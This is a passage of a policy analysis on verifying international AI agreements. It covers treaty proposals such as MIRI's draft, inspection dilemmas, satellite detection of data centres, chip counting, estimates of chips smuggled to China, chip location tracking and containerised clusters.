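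## The view that verified agreement must come before force

Advocates of verified agreement want rival states to declare their compute and admit inspectors first, and to consider coercion only against a state that has broken the rules. They doubt that any state can tell from outside whether a rival has a secret data centre. A ban on new chips would slow the growth of such a data centre, but the state imposing the ban still wouldn't know whether there was one.

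Satellites and spies can show the broad shape of a rival's AI effort, such as how much it is investing in compute and electricity. But a state can't reliably learn in detail what another state's computers are doing without that state's help, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. They cite the late Cold War, when new ways of checking missiles gave negotiators more options and eventually made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

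These papers examine whether states could check compliance with an agreement. They don't argue that force must wait for one, but the case for putting agreement first depends heavily on whether compliance can be checked.

### Declared and undeclared compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the AI work a state declares follows the rules, and rule out work it hasn't declared. The RAND working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been formally peer reviewed. It covers only large-scale work, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months.

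A state would report which models it had trained on its declared compute, and with what data and code. Inspectors would first check that the report was true, for instance by repeating part of the training and comparing results. They would then check that the rules allowed the work, because a state could report a training run honestly and still break the rules, perhaps hoping that nobody would notice a missing approval.

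To catch undeclared work on chips they know about, inspectors can compare what a data centre could have computed with what its operator claims it computed. But a state could also hide compute from inspectors by keeping chips in a separate building, in an unreported part of a known data centre, or scattered over many places.

Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will choose the method with the lowest chance of detection. Suppose inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching a false report but only a 40 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre. The cheat will build a hidden data centre, so the overall chance of detection is only 40 per cent. Better checks on declared sites would not raise that figure. This is approximate, since hiding a data centre might cost so much that a state would rather risk cheating in a declared one.

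An agreement does make secret data centres much easier to judge. Once a state has promised to declare all its large data centres, a secret one breaks the agreement whatever it is used for.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three relying on technology and three on people. Each layer could in principle do both tasks alone. The first two columns of the table follow their descriptions, and the third is an inference about hidden sites.

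| Layer | What inspectors would learn | Use in finding hidden sites |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | What each chip has been doing, from records it keeps | Can expose a chip's past secret work, but only once inspectors have the chip |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Little, unless a hidden site exchanges data with a declared one |
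| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done | Indirect, because they make it harder to hide a project inside a declared site |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and are willing to report | Can supply the location and purpose of a site that satellites missed |
| Interviews with staff | Whether people's accounts of their work agree | Can expose gaps, such as a team that cannot explain what it did for a year |
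| National intelligence | What agencies collect through spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Can find a site without the rival's cooperation and justify an inspection |

The technical layers are much better for monitoring known buildings than for finding unknown ones. They help with hidden sites mainly when inspectors also track the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting chips to check that nobody has sent them to an undeclared data centre. If inspectors can follow every new chip from the factory to a declared building, a state that wants a secret site has to use older chips, smuggle new ones or build a secret factory.

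Because the layers are largely independent, a trick that defeats one should not defeat the rest. For example, forging a chip's records does not prevent an engineer from reporting the violation. If six layers were fully independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 98 per cent.

However, the three layers that depend on people (whistleblowing, interviews and spying) are less independent of each other than of the technology. A government can weaken all three at once by recruiting only loyal staff and keeping them on an isolated base. Suppose each layer has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a hidden site. If the layers are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 per cent. If security is so good in 30 per cent of cases that all three fail, that chance falls to about 68 per cent, even though each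 layer still succeeds half the time on average. These may be the only layers that help detect a secret site that never exchanges data with a declared one.

States would still need to spy on each other under an agreement, since inspectors need some reason to suspect one building rather than another. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommended in 2026 that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute unilaterally, which would be useful with or without an agreement. Baker and colleagues list intelligence as the one layer of verification that a state might be able to use without its rival's consent. They warn that other countries find its results harder to check, so an accusation based on secret sources may not persuade them.

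### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes a full treaty text with commentary. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, somewhat less than DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

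Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to move every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and submit a register of their location, type and number, with serial numbers where available. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had watched them being destroyed, so that a country could not hide working chips by reporting them as broken. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, and any factory where they could not do this would have to stop making them.

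Each government would search its own territory, using police, sales records and interviews with data-centre technicians. Domestic authorities can find much that foreign satellites can't, but a government that wants to keep a secret project won't search for it very hard. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this is a significant challenge. Their draft therefore forbids states from hiding anything from each other's national technical means, and offers whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad.

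It also allows for challenge inspections. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the coalition's Executive Council calling for an inspection, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. But the council would have to approve each one by consensus, and its only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection in its own territory.

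This is a serious weakness in the part of the agreement meant for hidden sites. Scher and colleagues partly make up for it by having the two countries run their own verification programmes, with access to everything the coalition's technical staff collect. A veto would also probably make the other side suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could count refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and note that nuclear inspectors already presume that refusal indicates a violation.

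A country that suspected another of cheating would ask it for an explanation, and the other would have five days to give one. The council could then order closer monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage a project, seize chips or bomb a data centre, whether or not the target had signed the agreement. The attacker would normally have to try measures such as sanctions first, and it would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and stop once the threat had ended. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

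MIRI's draft would let a state act on "credible evidence" without the council's permission, so it is more permissive than the view that force should only follow a proven violation. The stricter rule is hard to apply to hidden compute, because a state can prevent proof by refusing access. MIRI's rule avoids this problem but brings back some of the danger that the agreement was supposed to remove, since governments may again attack on uncertain intelligence. They would at least have better evidence than they do now, including the rival's register and its answers to questions.

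Baker and colleagues suggest intermediate responses to ambiguous evidence. Inspectors could ask for clarification, investigate further, demand more intrusive checks, or require the operator to switch off a cluster temporarily. These steps suit a dispute about a known data centre but are less useful when a state denies that the data centre exists.

MIRI's draft would also put pressure on countries that never joined, not only on those that broke the agreement. Members would by default refuse to sell them AI chips or chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues see this as an incentive to sign, but a country that preferred to stay out might reasonably call it a sanction. So in their version, agreement comes before force between the two main powers, but smaller countries could face coercion without having agreed to anything.

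### Three inspections or seven

Daley, in an August 2026 article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. He starts with the negotiations over a complete nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, where they could also spy.

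Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and no technical expert had calculated either. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never reached a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection.

MIRI's limit of 20 inspections is a similar judgement, and Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. If a country had 200 suspicious buildings and one hid a data centre, 20 random inspections would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it within a year. Doubling the number of inspections would raise the chance only to 20 per cent. If an informant narrowed the list to 40 buildings, 20 inspections would have a 50 per cent chance. Improving the information that guides inspections is probably more useful than arguing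 over their number.

Daley thinks AI makes the old dilemma worse because inspectors can learn a lot from harmless-looking data. To check the size of a training run, they might ask for records of a cluster's chips, network traffic and hours of operation. They could use the same records to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's computing is, and how quickly it could mobilise in a crisis. They could also store the data and analyse it later with better AI. The inspected state might respond by releasing less data. Inspectors would then be less certain of compliance, and politicians who opposed the agreement could use that uncertainty to demand still more access.

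The main reply is that technology can prove compliance without revealing the secrets around it. Confidential computing is a hardware feature that lets two parties feed encrypted data into a program they have both examined in advance. The inspected state could supply its model and the inspector a test, and the program would release only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic and the software group OpenMined, although Baker and colleagues expect hackers could break current versions. Harack and colleagues propose building a special data centre, checked by both sides, to run such tests.

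Daley wants the inspected state to be able to confirm exactly what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He says that whether monitoring of frontier compute could meet that standard against a hostile government is conjecture. His argument is convincing for declared data centres, where every extra measurement may reveal something valuable. Confidential computing could reduce the problem there if engineers made it secure. It would help very little with a challenge inspection of a military base, because inspectors have to enter the base to find out whether it has any chips to test.

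Daley also doubts that a clear leader would join an agreement. He imagines a modest one in which the United States and China warn each other before large training runs but don't limit them. Each might accept this if it expected any lead to be temporary, but a country that expected to keep its lead would lose by warning its rival. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful because fear of a shared catastrophe has brought rivals together before, as after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They may be right, but leaders can't count on a crisis that creates this fear without hurting anyone.

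### Whether a register becomes a target list

According to Daley's summary, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the access a state needs to judge whether a rival is complying can also reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a war. The problem is worst where inspectors have to enter sites that mix permitted and forbidden work, as dual-use installations may.

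Baker and colleagues apply the argument to data centres. They accept that an enemy could use a country's declaration of its compute to choose military targets, but answer that a similar risk didn't stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were. They add that states could also protect themselves through deterrence and by shielding their data centres. Scher and colleagues cite the 1991 START treaty, under which the two countries exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared strategic weapons.

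These precedents show that rivals can sometimes accept the exposure. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are, so a register would mostly reveal smaller ones, which an attacker working alone would be most likely to miss.

In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues treat this exposure partly as an advantage. They want chips gathered into fewer places, where they are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable, and they expect this to strengthen deterrence by denial. An agreement could therefore make preventive attack more effective by reducing the hidden compute that would otherwise survive it. A government that understood this might well hesitate to sign, or might sign and hide some of its chips.

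### How ready the tools are

Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. States could, for example, install purpose-built verification equipment in data centres and send its output to the jointly checked facility for analysis. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project.

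Baker and colleagues similarly write that states could begin using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence with relatively little preparation, but that the layers built on chips, network taps and sensors will probably remain open to cheating until engineers solve many problems and others try hard to break their solutions. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips secure enough for remote monitoring would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress towards developing them. Their draft therefore starts with inspectors stationed beside the chips.

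Delay also makes the search harder. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two thirds each year. If that continued for five years, about 40 chips could do work that now takes 10,000. Intelligence services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but 40 chips would fit in a single room. This is why MIRI also wants to restrict research on better algorithms, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. The Oxford report's pessimistic assumptions allow for rapid progress in algorithms, but equipment that can verify a small data centre's work can't be installed until someone finds the data centre.

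### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and planned a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes these as voluntary confidence-building measures with no means of verification or enforcement.

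In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described what Washington expected from the dialogue. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he mentioned the incident channel, sharing good practice for testing advanced models before release, and keeping humans in command. Shared testing methods might one day help inspectors judge a declared model, but they wouldn't help anyone find an undeclared data centre. Each government would also decide for itself which incidents to report through the channel.

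After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not mention inspections or declarations of compute. The promise would be very hard to check in any case, since Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI weapons to remain limited even after five years of work.

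The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that Trump and Xi had promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump said on the day they met that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. His administration was acting unilaterally instead, and three days earlier had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

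## How much fixed compute can be located

A government can look for AI hardware by searching for the buildings that house it, or by counting the chips that factories have made and trying to work out where they went. Searching works well for large, undisguised sites. Counting gives a better estimate of how much hardware the search has missed, but it seldom reveals where that hardware is.

### What searchers can observe

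Heat is the clearest outward sign of a data centre because the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares satellites with the other ways of finding compute, and the table follows its analysis.

| Method | What it can observe | What it needs from the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Cooling equipment and the size of the building | Nothing |
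| Aircraft and drones | The same exterior, in finer detail and from the side | Access to its airspace |
| Electricity records | Heavy demand that barely changes between day and night | Help from the power company |
| Signals interception | Data entering and leaving the site | Nothing, in principle |
| Ground sensors | Vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions | Permission to place them nearby, or a secret way of doing so |
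| People and documents | Staff, suppliers, permits and sales records | Varies, since a spy needs no permission but an inspector does |

A state searching alone can therefore rely on satellites, interception and spies, but it can't count on the overflights or electricity records that would be available to inspectors under an agreement.

Interception is of limited use because the chips in a training run exchange their data inside the building. The outside traffic is modest and irregular, consisting mostly of incoming datasets, software updates and saved copies of the model. Somebody has to suspect a site before putting a ground sensor beside it. Ground sensors may help most with underground sites, where satellite images show little.

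A steady load of 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100-equivalents need, stands out in a power company's records, but it doesn't prove that the customer is training AI. Koopmanschap and Barten point to 137 cryptocurrency mines the US government has identified, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and chip factories that also run day and night.

A site that generates its own power may not appear in the utility's records, though it can leave other traces. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the AI company xAI installed gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi to start powering Colossus 2, its data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, uses turbine permits, land-use maps and pictures of cooling equipment to estimate how much compute a site has. This works for commercial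 projects in a country that publishes its permits, but a government would be unlikely to publish permits for a secret project.

### How size affects detection

Operators of data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents install tall rows of cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The building can be as small as 2,000 square metres, which is unusual for one with such equipment. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do.

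At 1,000 H100-equivalents, operators more often use air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. Photographs of the roof would give an analyst little reason to single out the building. At 100 H100-equivalents, the hardware fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive cooling.

Lowering the size threshold also adds many more candidate sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Pilz and Heim thought their count of the large ones was probably too low, because it left out many company-owned and Chinese facilities. The figures cover data centres of every kind, so an analyst who finds one still has to establish that it holds AI chips.

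Smaller sites are also harder to find through human sources. They employ fewer people, buy less and attract less attention from neighbours, so there are fewer chances for someone to talk or a document to surface.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers can still find most sites near 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has hidden them, but that detection becomes much harder below that. They recommend satellites as a first filter, with other methods to check the results. Checking is necessary because false positives can outnumber real sites. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings of plausible size, and 50 of them are data centres above 10 megawatts. A program that finds all 50 but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will list about 1,050 buildings, and fewer than one in twenty will be a data centre. Inspectors could start visiting the buildings on that list, but a general could not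 use it to plan an air strike.

### Clymer's satellite test

The main evidence for the 10-megawatt line is a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the 0.5-megawatt sites was a small university cluster.

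Clymer doesn't say how many larger sites were tested, and a perfect score means little without that number. If there were ten and the classifier found them all, its true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 74 per cent. The equivalent figure would be about 90 per cent with 30 sites and about 97 per cent with 100. Clymer also doesn't report how often the classifier mistook an ordinary building for a data centre, which determines how long the list of suspected sites would be.

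Four misses are also a small sample. A method that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. The largest site missed had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. A cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents falls in that range and could be easy or nearly impossible to find.

Koopmanschap and Barten accept that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis. They argue that one study is enough to show that detection is possible at that scale, but not to establish the smallest site anyone could find. That seems right, because Clymer used openly available material, whereas an intelligence agency can compare its own images with intercepted messages and informants' reports. The test therefore probably understates what a major power could find among ordinary sites.

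The amount of compute that fits below Clymer's line may also grow. Cooling equipment reveals how much heat a site produces, and newer chips do more computing for the same heat. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one of Google's data centres in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, or about 8,400 H100-equivalents for every 10 megawatts. Epoch projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, or about 22,900 for every 10 megawatts. If that projection is right, a building just below the line in 2028 could hold more than two and a half times as much compute as in 2026, and satellites would have to improve to keep finding sites of the same computing power.

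### Sites that someone has hidden

Clymer's result applies to ordinary facilities, not ones a government was trying to hide. Concealment can weaken every signal in the table, though it means giving up some money, speed and convenience. Koopmanschap and Barten no longer rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents once they allow for concealment, though they think a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

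This claim is much weaker than saying that such sites exist or are likely. Koopmanschap and Barten describe concealment as under-investigated and attach no probability to it. A proper test would require analysts to find sites that someone had tried hard to disguise and whose locations the organisers already knew. Intelligence agencies may have run such tests, but outsiders have none for concealed sites comparable to Clymer's.

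An attacker faces a very wide range of uncertainty. A rival with a million H100-equivalents could have 10,000 of them (1 per cent) at a hidden site, or 100,000 (10 per cent). Defenders of MAIM could dismiss the smaller site more easily, depending on what each could train.

### Counting chips

If researchers know how many AI chips exist and where most of them are, they can also estimate roughly, by subtraction, how many remain to be found. Koopmanschap and Barten take their totals from Epoch, which tracks sales of leading AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon.

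The figure of 20.2 million chips is almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Google's holding at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch's later correction confirms the unit, since the error had added about a million H100-equivalents, or about 5 per cent of the total (Epoch AI, 2026).

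Epoch converts chips to H100 equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. By that measure, one Google TPUv7 chip equals about 2.3 H100s, so the number of physical chips an inspector would have to count differs from 20.2 million.

| | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Assigned to a named company | 15.7 million | 78% |
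| Assigned to Chinese buyers as a group | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Assigned to other owners, known and unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |
| In data centres that Epoch has identified | about 3 million | 15% |

The last row overlaps with the others because most of the chips Epoch has located also have a named owner. Epoch knows, at least approximately, who owns nearly four fifths of the world's AI compute, but it has found the buildings that house less than a sixth of it.

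Epoch AI inferred who owns the 15.7 million indirectly, although Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as traced to their owners. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch divided that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checked the results against reported capital spending. It assigned Google's own chips to Google and Amazon's to Amazon. This is a sensible way to estimate how much each company owns, but it can't show where any particular chip is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also describes the project as tracking ownership, not use, so chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft count as Microsoft's.

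The total also goes out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a listing from late November 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, a tenth of the computing power of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If the whole stock grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and a register that was complete in January would by then cover less than half of it.

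Epoch has since used customs records to estimate where chips end up. It finds that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including Chinese-made chips. The table puts China's share at 6 per cent, but leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch's central estimate of smuggling would raise the table's figure to about 9 per cent, so smuggling may account for most of the gap, though the two methods differ in other ways.

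### Why an unlocated chip may not be hidden

Epoch AI looked only for data centres large and visible enough to confirm from public sources, so its figures do not show that 85 per cent of the world's AI compute is hidden. According to Epoch's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025. Much of that hardware is presumably in ordinary commercial data centres that Epoch has not catalogued.

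Some of it may not have been in a data centre yet. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Another few weeks or months can pass before the chips are running. Until then they may be in a warehouse, where satellite imagery won't reveal them as a working cluster.

Whether a chip is hidden also depends on who is looking. The US government could ask Google for the address of every data centre it owns. The Chinese government would have to rely on satellites, spies and published documents, from which it may well learn most of what it wants to know. Epoch's 15 per cent is the share that a small group of outside researchers has confirmed. Both governments have probably located much more of each other's compute, though neither has published how much.

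A chip with a known owner can still be in a secret building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers to trace many of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that have no named company attached, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. But a hidden cluster could be larger, because a company whose purchases are well known could still let its government choose where to put some of the chips. It could also be much smaller, because the remaining million could belong to hundreds of small firms and universities with nothing to hide. The figure is useful for showing that some chips are unaccounted for, but it is a poor guide to how large a secret site might be.

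Public information about China's AI computing power is especially limited. An older Epoch AI dataset of AI clusters covered only about 2 per cent of the Nvidia chips designed for sale there, although Epoch estimated that it covered 10 to 20 per cent of all Chinese computing power for the years up to 2024. Coverage of the biggest sites is improving. In November 2026 Epoch published an analysis of a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, putting its capacity at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. Epoch could estimate the site's size from outside, but only after learning that it existed.

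### Chips smuggled to China

Chips smuggled into China despite American export controls give researchers an unusual chance to study deliberately hidden compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

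Epoch reached it by estimating the same flow at two points. For diversion, meaning chips that leave the legitimate supply chain, researchers compiled allegations from American indictments and press investigations, which covered about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine tenths of that total comes from two cases, one involving servers made by the American company Supermicro and the other involving chips apparently missing from the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. Most of the allegations remain unproven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

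To account for undetected diversion, the researchers assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of the total, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent. They chose the central value partly by comparison with tax evasion, where the authorities detect about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33 per cent. After also allowing for false or exaggerated allegations, they estimated total diversion at 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

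Epoch estimated resale by multiplying the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell. Reporters had found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Their sales volumes were much less certain, so Epoch used a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year for a typical dealer, and higher volumes for the months in 2025 when Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. Epoch also allowed for buyers who arranged their own imports without a dealer. The result was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch's final estimate combines this result with its estimate for diversion, giving diversion more weight.

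The similarity of the two results is encouraging but not very strong evidence. Both rely heavily on journalists, they include some of the same shipments, and their intervals are so wide that they would probably have overlapped anyway. The other published estimates aren't independent either. CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch took much of its resale model from that work, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used it as the starting point for an estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

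Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with smuggling on the scale that Epoch estimates, though it doesn't show which chips were in the servers. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through routes including university purchases and shipments via South-East Asia.

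Smuggled chips are a good test of how well a state can account for hardware, because the United States had a strong motive to stop the smuggling and considerable power over the seller. It still lost track of a large quantity. If American planners knew the location of all 1.12 million H100-equivalents that China had bought legally or made itself, but none of the smuggled ones, they would have located 63 per cent of China's compute on Epoch's central estimate of smuggled compute. The figure would be 79 per cent at the low end of Epoch's interval and 41 per cent at the high end.

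The true position is probably better than that, because a smuggled chip can end up in a visible data centre. Smugglers hide the purchase, but the buyer may have no reason to hide the building, since selling these chips isn't illegal inside China. Where buyers took only a few hundred at a time, as some dealers described, the chips may be in rooms far too small for Clymer's classifier to detect. But the large shipments in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases could have filled several sites with a good chance of being found by satellite.

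Epoch's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, though American officials may be able to find those chips through the companies that own them.

### Following chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends building verification around chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Covert data centres may be hard to detect, and distributed training will increasingly let many sites work as one, so even a complete list of large data centres could omit an important project. Very few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors can start with a small number of places. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centres, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable.

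Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by considering project size. An inspector who tracks each chip from the factory does not need to find small sites. Smuggling is easier when a dangerous project needs fewer chips, because there are fewer to steal, but unlike satellite detection, tracking does not stop working below a particular size. As a last resort, governments could halt chip production. Secret factories for advanced chips look infeasible for now because they would have to be so large and complex.

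Chips already in use have to be located through a separate inventory, because tracking new chips does not cover them. Any chips the inventory misses will remain untracked.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much compute would be missing at the start of an imagined agreement between the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and the sales records of Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. A reader's comment on *Plan A*, the group's list of suggestions for further research, quotes a related estimate that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. That range is an 80 per cent interval and assumes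 that both governments carry out their plans competently.

These numbers are much more optimistic than the record on smuggling, where even Epoch's central estimate is about 3 per cent of world compute. This is partly because both governments would open sales records and admit auditors under an agreement. The AI Futures Project also says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. A small percentage can also be a large amount of compute. According to the reader's comment, the median amount diverted is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than all the compute that Epoch assigned to Chinese buyers at the end of 2025, because the scenario assumes a far larger world stock by the time of the deal.

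Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to track chips once inspectors have counted them. Inspectors could visit data centres, check the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. They could do this immediately, but only where a government let them in. Alternatively, manufacturers could build chips that report their own location, or add a second processor that does so.

A location check of this kind measures how quickly a chip answers messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Timing the chip's answers to several servers narrows the area further. The chip signs each answer with a secret digital key to prove its identity. Someone who extracted the key could put it in another device and make the chip appear to be somewhere it wasn't, so Scher and Thiergart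 think the method will probably require better chip security.

The check can be designed to reveal only a chip's general location. That may be enough for an export-control officer to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is now in China, but it would be of little use for targeting an airstrike. A chip that its owner has disconnected can't respond at all, so the officer would know that something was wrong but not where to look.

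The US Congress is considering requiring such checks. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in 2026 with overwhelming support. The act would direct the Commerce Department's export-control bureau to require location tracking for advanced chips sold abroad. Senators added a companion version to their annual defence bill, but Congress had not given the measure final approval as of early October.

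The bill covers American exports, so it wouldn't reveal the location of chips that China makes itself. In April 2026 Epoch reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia within the past year as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. Smugglers have already delivered hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents that weren't subject to any such requirement. American officials would still have to find all of that hardware by looking for the buildings that house it or recruiting someone who had worked in them.

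## Mobile, dispersed and dual-use installations

A rival could put chips in shipping containers or on the seabed, divide a training run among many small sites, or use an ordinary, publicly known commercial data centre, rather than train its model at a single large site built for the purpose.

### Containers

DUG, an Australian computing company, sells a 40-foot container that holds more than 850 H100s and gives off about 1 megawatt of heat. The buyer must supply the electricity and an external cooling system. Twelve of these containers would hold about 10,000 H100s, and a cluster of 100,000 would need nearly 120.

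A smaller, 10-foot DUG unit needs only power and can be working within hours of delivery. It handles up to 80 kilowatts, enough for about 70 H100s at the same power per chip. DUG designed it for inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests) rather than training.

*The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that builders now assemble some of the world's largest fixed data centres from factory-made parts, and that entire data halls sometimes arrive by road. An analyst who sees modules on a truck therefore can't infer from them that a rival is building a mobile cluster.

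Moving a container is much easier than training a frontier model in one, because a frontier run needs many containers working together. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) describes the wiring that any large cluster needs. Copper cables between racks work over about 3 metres, and the usual optical cables over about 50 metres. One standard design for 8,192 chips has 256 switches next to the servers and another 36 to connect those switches. A crew moving such a cluster would have to take all this apart and rebuild it.

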